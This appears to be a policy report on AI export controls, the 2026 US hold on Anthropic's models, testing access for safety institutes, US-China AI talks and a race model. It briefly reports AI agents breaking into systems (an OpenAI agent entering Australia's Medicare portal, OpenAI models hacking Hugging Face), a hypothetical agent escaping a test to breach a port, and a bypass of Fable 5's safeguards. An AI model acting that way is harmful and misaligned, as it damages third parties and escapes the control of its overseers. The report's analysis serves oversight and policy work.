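Besides information about security flaws, the United States can withhold AI technology from other countries. It does this through export controls, which require a government licence to provide listed goods, technology or access to certain foreign users. Since 2022 it has applied these controls mainly to chips. In June 2026 it also applied them to two finished models, and in October China proposed its own controls on AI technology.

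### How the chip rules work

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. The first broad US rule on selling such chips to China took effect in October 2022, under President Biden, and his administration tightened it a year later. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that both versions also restricted the advanced machines that make chips.

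The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, uses a chip's "total processing performance" as its main test of whether the chip needs an export licence. This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS controls chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the limit.

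The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it also had a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for China. The 2023 revision dropped that condition and added limits on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a performance score of about 2,370 and falls just outside the new limits.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained shut out. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

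Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20, and in July it said it would grant such licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS then began to consider applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default.

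Supporters of these sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on American chips. But the same administration has argued that China must not catch up, and a fee does not limit how a buyer uses a chip. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

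### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese laboratory can rent time on an American chip in another country's data centre without importing the chip. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

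*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas computing. The rule's effect will depend on whether BIS can find out who is renting. Renters are harder to trace than chips, which stay in one place and have serial numbers, because a customer can rent through an intermediary in a third country.

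### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Exporters would need a licence for 26 and could not export the other 14. The public could comment until 15 November.

The AI entries include technology for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). There are large exemptions:

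- Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A company would fall under the controls if it deployed the model abroad.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or research papers, is exempt.
- Companies exporting open-source technology that is not yet public would get simpler licensing.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the first exemption as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access to it. The controls would therefore not affect the Chinese models that people around the world have already downloaded, but could slow the release of later models.

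Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and this requirement lasts until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the consultant Leonhard Xu says that the requirement covers exports already under way, but that control does not mean a ban in most cases. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, adds that registration could affect foreign investments and sales of intellectual property.

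Token Runner presents the draft as China's answer to the American chip rules of 2022, though it came four years later. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. China may simply have more to protect now, since its models are good enough for rivals to want the technology behind them. The Trivium China Podcast discussed reports in July that the ministry was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls on model weights. The trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might soon retaliate.

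### The hold on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group in Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their software.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

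The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but if the result is right, the order withheld from foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

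In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. All were American organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

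The legal basis was new in several ways. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

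The law firm says BIS had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to foreigners everywhere.

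Lawyers disagreed about whether the order would survive in court. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed more doubt, partly because the letter did not name any controlled item that the models would help someone make. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

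Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The order it received did not meet that description, because it came by letter and relied on evidence that the company had heard only orally. OpenAI received no such order, but it limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners that month at the government's request.

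### How allies reacted

The order treated a hospital in Germany the same way as a military laboratory in China. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later. Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, replied that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

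At the G7 summit in France that week, President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist" but also saw the order as a wake-up call about AI's dangers, the Grenada Chronicle reported. More than 170 technology executives complained in an open letter that the curbs took the strongest tools away from cybersecurity defenders, according to DW.

At the same summit, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to frontier models, CEPA reports. This would be better for allies than a general ban, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

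Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the order undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology. He recalls that the distrust outlasted the US government's reforms. He counts 46 countries publicly funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Many of these projects must have begun before June, so the order can't have caused them, but it gave their supporters a good argument.

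### What Pax Silica members are promised

The administration's main offer to friendly countries is Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative the State Department launched in December 2025. Ten partners joined at its second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026: the EU and three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and Kazakhstan. This brought the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 affiliated countries took part, according to Tanner and colleagues.

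Members sign a nonbinding declaration that encourages them to work together on the "strategic stacks" of the supply chain. The most concrete benefit so far is money for faster shipping. The State Department plans three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds repurposed from an American law on chip manufacturing. The agreements would support a platform that verifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from, so that customs officers can clear them sooner. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other members may follow.

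At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed the pro-growth Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. It has more signatories than Pax Silica, and signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

Neither status protected a country from the hold on Anthropic's models. On the second day of the summit, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations only, while governments that had just joined Pax Silica were still waiting for it. Because the declaration is nonbinding, Washington is free to do this again. Members may get chips through customs faster, but they are not guaranteed a licence to buy them.

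### Whether controls buy time for safety

Some people defend export controls by arguing that a lead over China gives American developers and governments time to make AI safe. This argument holds only if the controls preserve the lead and someone uses the extra time to work on safety.

The best open models are Chinese, and they are only months behind the best closed models on the market. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both estimates leave out models that American companies have not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

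A gap of three months matters more when models improve quickly. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the length of task a model can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks about 59% to 74% as long.

The gap in computing power is far wider. The panel estimates the United States' share of the largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. Export controls are one cause. Chan told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, and Moonshot's reported fears about losing overseas chips support that assessment.

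But Chinese companies also have less money than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's rate. Chinese companies would probably still have much less computing power even if they could buy any chip.

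Chinese laboratories have kept close anyway. Chan says the likely reasons are more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He thinks distillation explains only part of their progress, because they have also published real innovations. If so, tighter controls on chips or accounts would close off only some of these routes.

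The best argument for controls is that they give defenders time before a new capability reaches a model that anyone can download. If a closed American model can find a serious software flaw six months before a downloadable one can, defenders have six months to fix it. Project Glasswing is an attempt to use that time. The American lead also matters because, as Chan notes, CAISI and others have found that Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards.

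This argument supports controls on chips better than the June order. Defenders need the model to find the flaws, and the order took it away from all of them for two to three weeks, including foreign defenders whose systems American companies and citizens also use. Chatham House adds that withholding a model just before its release does not slow frontier development.

The export rules don't require developers to use a lead for safety work. Testing during the government's voluntary access period, which lasts up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409, could take up about a third of a three-month lead, but a company could also spend all three months training its next model. Since January 2025, the stated aim of American policy has been dominance, which is a reason to extend the lead rather than use it up.

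### Self-reliance and cooperation

The opposite claim is that controls push China to make its own chips and leave it less willing to cooperate. Good evidence supports the first part. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips. Chan reports that Chinese companies had nearly 41% by 2025, and that Huawei accounted for about half of that share. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

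China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its largest chip manufacturer was founded in 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan thinks two rounds of American action, against Huawei in Trump's first term and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, made this ambition urgent.

Market share also overstates how far China has come. When BIS stops Nvidia from selling its best chips, Chinese companies gain share even if their products have not improved. Individual Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's latest. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so they have to use older ones in more steps, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one. Chan concludes that controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later.

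In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, describes a dilemma much older than AI. He recalls that strict controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. Loose controls also fail, he says, because some exports always reach the wrong buyer, and this matters more now that the United States has a close competitor. He prefers to "run faster", which would strengthen the American lead but leaves the effect on safety unresolved.

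The evidence that controls prevent cooperation with China is weaker. The Biden administration tightened the chip rules in October 2023, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. But a general declaration requires little of either side, and joint technical work would be harder. If the United States again treated access to a model as an export, an American developer would need a licence before a Chinese institute could test the model. China's draft might create a similar problem for a foreign institute wanting to run an unreleased Chinese model on its own computers.

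With allies, the damage to cooperation is easier to see, because it has already affected their testers.

### Testing models that institutes cannot reach

A safety institute can test any publicly available model, but it learns more with special access. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a test of three OpenAI models in a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the cyber safeguards were switched off for the testers, so the results do not describe the public versions. They show what an attacker might do with a stolen or jailbroken copy. A tester with an ordinary account might have recorded only refusals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators need more access as models become more capable.

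Britain used to get such access early. In April 2026 its institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings within six days of the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release.

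On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time the company had left the British out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain why. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

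Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Citing a Politico story, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But only a few weeks earlier, the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy is either newer than the official suggested or allows foreign tests after the American ones.

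The EU has waited longer. After months of talks, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, when Mythos 5.1 was already out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The US government has a reason to test first, because a model that finds unknown security flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. Little is lost if the American review is short and the British one follows before release. If the British test comes after release, its findings can still help defenders, but the developer can no longer respond to them by holding the model back or improving its safeguards first.

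Relying on one country's testers also removes the kind of check that exposed Singapore's parsing problem in the Network's first joint test. If only CAISI or the NSA has had access to a closed model, other governments have to accept the American result without checking it.

After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for the tests. It did not promise the same to foreign institutes. Kerry recommends that Washington review leading models together with the Network. The export rules need not prevent this. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted selected organisations from a licence requirement, and a future order could exempt the institutes of the other nine members in the same way.

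## Talks between the United States and China

China is outside the International Network, so its government discusses AI risks with the US government mostly in direct talks. In September 2026 both governments announced in writing that they would hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Most of the other agreements that officials described that year, including one on military decisions, are known only from spoken remarks.

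### The first attempt, in 2024

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as President Biden and President Xi had agreed at a summit in San Francisco. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), officials exchanged views on the technology's risks and on global governance. That November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

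The Lima statement required little of either country, because neither had an obvious reason to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither can check the other's compliance without inspecting its nuclear command systems. Some observers still saw the statement as a sign that the dialogue could extend to other military questions. But the governments did not schedule a second round after Trump took office in January 2025, and the next AI dialogue came about 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

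### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and said on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side on AI, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Such a protocol would not restrain either government. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

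Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng began the dialogue in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

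In public, Trump seemed less interested. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

The written results came out over the next two days. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) contains the same two items. According to the fact sheet, both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term,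 but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The name itself hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to check any agreement that one side announces against the other side's text.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes its remarks on AI to Xi alone, who said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It also reports a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so presenting the AI remarks as Xi's own was probably deliberate.

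The accounts compare as follows:

| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May: dialogue | The two countries will "start talking" | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue | Officials' remarks on both sides |
| Beijing, May: guardrails | The leaders discussed "possibly" working on them together | "Constructive exchanges" on AI | Trump's and Bessent's remarks |
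| Washington, September: dialogue | Next meeting by November | Next exchange in November | Written statements from both |
| Washington, September: incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Written statements from both |
| Washington, September: name of the technology | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" | American written statement only |
| Shenzhen, November: guardrails | The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance | Xi urged coordination on safety risks | Press report; Chinese written account of Xi's remarks |
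| Shenzhen, November: military decisions | Humans must be involved | No mention | Bessent's remarks only |

### The reported agreement on military decisions

Bessent described the military agreement on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. The Chinese account of the meeting, published by Xinhua, does not mention the agreement.

Bessent's descriptions of the agreement differ. In the interview, reported by Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

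If an officer approves an attack on an airfield and software then picks each target without human approval, the last version allows it because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version may forbid it, because choosing a target is also a military decision. Software that blocks an incoming cyberattack within milliseconds raises the same problem, since no human could act in time. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who studies one proposed strike for an hour or one who approves a hundred in a morning.

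Even a precise agreement would be hard to verify, because the evidence would be in each military's own records. The two governments could still define what they meant, and a planned memorandum on crisis communication would be a suitable place to do so. Their militaries agreed in September to conclude the memorandum as soon as possible, though China's summary of the plan does not mention AI.

### The round planned for November

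It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. A week later, five days after the summit, the Chinese outlet Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still listed the next round for November.

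The governments may have meant the leaders' conversation to count as the November exchange. If so, it fell short of what Bessent had described, because after returning home he spoke about military decisions rather than testing methods.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* on 2 October. The post cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. They would start with what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The post also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could start building trust with China while Washington moved slowly.

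### How an incident channel would work

The two governments have not published a procedure for the incident channel. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. A working channel would involve roughly these steps:

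1. The company notices what the agent has done and tries to stop it.
2. The company tells a designated office in the US government.
3. That office decides whether the incident is serious enough to report, and which details it can share.
4. The office alerts a named contact in China, explaining which system the agent entered, when and how, and whether it is still active.
5. The Chinese contact confirms that the message is genuine and warns the port, whose staff check their own records.
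6. China replies with what the port found and any questions, and the two sides stay in touch until the agent is gone.

The main benefit is that China would hear an explanation before drawing its own conclusion. Investigators at the port might trace the break-in to American servers and assume that the US government was behind it. Bessent said in his November speech that one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems."

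Governments would use the channel between them only at the fourth step, and the longest delay may come before that. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, the company took 83 days to tell the agency that ran the portal. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have gone unused for most of that time unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner. Before the September talks, according to Reuters, American officials suggested that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This would leave the first two steps to the companies.

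Without shared definitions, each country could misread the other's silence on the channel. If the United States reports only incidents that cause physical damage, while China expects to hear about any agent that escapes its developer's control, the United States will not report the break-in at the port. When China finds out, it may suspect a cover-up even though the United States followed its own rule. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

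Contacts matter as much as definitions, because an alert is useless if nobody with authority reads it, as Australia's slow response to OpenAI's email showed. The two countries' existing hotlines have a mixed record, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank that supports the talks. Officials who know each other would also find it easier to judge whether a message is sincere.

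Even a trusted contact can't prove that an incident was an accident. A government could attack a port and then blame a runaway agent. The agent's logs would be the best evidence of what happened, but they might reveal how the model works and which security flaws it used. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a commentary by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du published by the University of Technology Sydney, points out that whoever discloses a failure bears the consequences and may expose weaknesses to attackers. Governments will therefore be tempted to report only what the other side is likely to discover anyway.

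### Warning signs agreed in advance

An incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree beforehand on signs that a dangerous capability is near. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. If the signs showed that a capability was approaching faster than safeguards were improving, developers in both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work. The two governments would need to agree only that neither wants a catastrophe, and could still disagree on privacy, censorship and military policy.

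But the proposal requires a lot of disclosure. The table's first column lists the signs Wagman suggests, and the other two cover what using them would involve.

| Warning sign | What each side would have to reveal | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much more AI research by itself | How much of each laboratory's research its models do | A rival could estimate how fast the laboratory will improve |
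| Models try harder to manipulate evaluations | Test results and examples of the behaviour | The examples expose weak safeguards |
| Biological or cyber capabilities rise sharply | Scores on dangerous-capability tests | The scores may hint at what the state's own hackers can do |
| Use of computing power grows unusually fast | How many chips each laboratory uses, and for what | China might have to admit how it obtained restricted chips |
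| Developers adopt practices that make AI systems harder for humans to follow | Details of how they train and run their models | The details are trade secrets |

Outsiders can check computing power most easily, because large data centres need big buildings and a lot of electricity, though satellite pictures don't show what the chips are doing. The share of research done by AI is much harder to check because the evidence is in a company's internal records.

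The two countries would also disagree about where to set the limits. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so a limit on the total amount would affect American companies first. A limit on how fast computing power grows might restrict China more, because it is trying to catch up.

Each side could reveal less by reporting that it had crossed a threshold without giving the figure. The other side would then need to trust the report or accept an evaluator that both had approved. Wagman wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side prefers to comply, though she does not expect perfect verification. Game theory can make this condition for compliance more precise.

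Other proposals require less disclosure. Zhang and Du suggest that the two countries cooperate to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through other countries and shared software. Neither side would have to slow its development or share its frontier models, but both would have to admit to incidents. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that the United States might gain from publishing some safety methods even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use them in open models that people download around the world. Publication is therefore the easiest of these proposals to start with, since it does not depend on the other side's honesty, but neither government would learn from it what its rival was building.

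### Reasons to talk, and reasons for doubt

The United States and China have reason to hold talks because a model that escaped human control or helped terrorists could harm both countries, whichever one built it. The Center for American Progress argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to take this risk seriously, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. They may worry most about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors, and talks are one way for them to learn how the US government plans to prevent that.

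Cyber defenders in one country may also need the other's technology. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them to fight the attack. Roytburg reports that the team used an open Chinese model instead.

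Opponents of an agreement fear that if both sides promised to slow down and only the United States did so, China could catch up or take the lead. Bessent made a similar argument on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China might also use safety talks to bargain for better chips, since looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September and the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations. The Center for American Progress supports the talks but warns that China has a long record of taking foreign companies' technology.

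These are good arguments against an unverifiable pause, but they are much weaker against an incident channel, which gives China little to exploit. Nothing the two governments have announced requires the United States to slow down or hand over a model. Bessent's reasoning also depends on a prediction about China that the talks could test.

China has its own reasons to doubt that an agreement would bind the United States. The Geneva dialogue stopped when the presidency changed hands, and Trump has withdrawn his predecessor's reporting rules for AI companies. Two days before the September summit, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Even if he promised Xi that American developers would slow down, he has no obvious general power to make them.

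In a post before the September talks, quoted in translation by the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster demanded that the talks distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that the United States first prove that its rules also bind American companies. The think tank replies that the second demand is mostly met, because Washington has restricted the release of American models but not of open Chinese ones. That is true of the June order against Anthropic, but the US government issued that order by letter and has kept its framework for testing frontier models secret. China can therefore see that Washington sometimes restrains its own companies, but cannot tell which rules it will apply next.

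Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects only modest steps. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Talking while tightening controls

Both countries moved to restrict access to AI technology during the autumn of the talks. China proposed export controls on AI technology on 16 October, about three weeks after the Washington summit. A month later, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

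In May, by contrast, Reuters reported during the Beijing summit that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by around ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. Fudan University found that Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. It gave as one reason China's concern that chips passing through the United States for testing might return with hidden weaknesses. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders".

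The two governments kept talking both when controls loosened and when they tightened. Rivals can cooperate to avoid accidents while competing for the lead, because neither loses its position by warning the other about a runaway agent. Bessent made a similar point about the military agreement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

But neither side has visibly given up anything in the talks so far, and nobody knows what they might have agreed to without the controls. The restrictions may also make Chinese officials suspect that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back. Pakistan, a founding member of China's WAICO, told the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

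Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they each name a contact and publish a list of incidents to report, the channel could start to work. If either side then reported an embarrassing incident that the other had not noticed, that would be much better evidence of cooperation than another statement about human control.

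## A formal model of a race between developers

Whether the United States and China would keep an agreement to slow AI development depends partly on what each would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to analyze these incentives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses it to explain why developers might take risks that none of them wants.

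### How the model works

Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

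A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and one leads by *D*. Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the trailing team has two options:

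- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the trailing team.
- It can overtake. To make up the gap, it must set its own safety just below *s* − *D*, so this is worth almost *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is better if *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team to overtake, so it chooses *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*). This matches the result in the paper. With a lead of 0.2, it gives:

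| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 | 80% |

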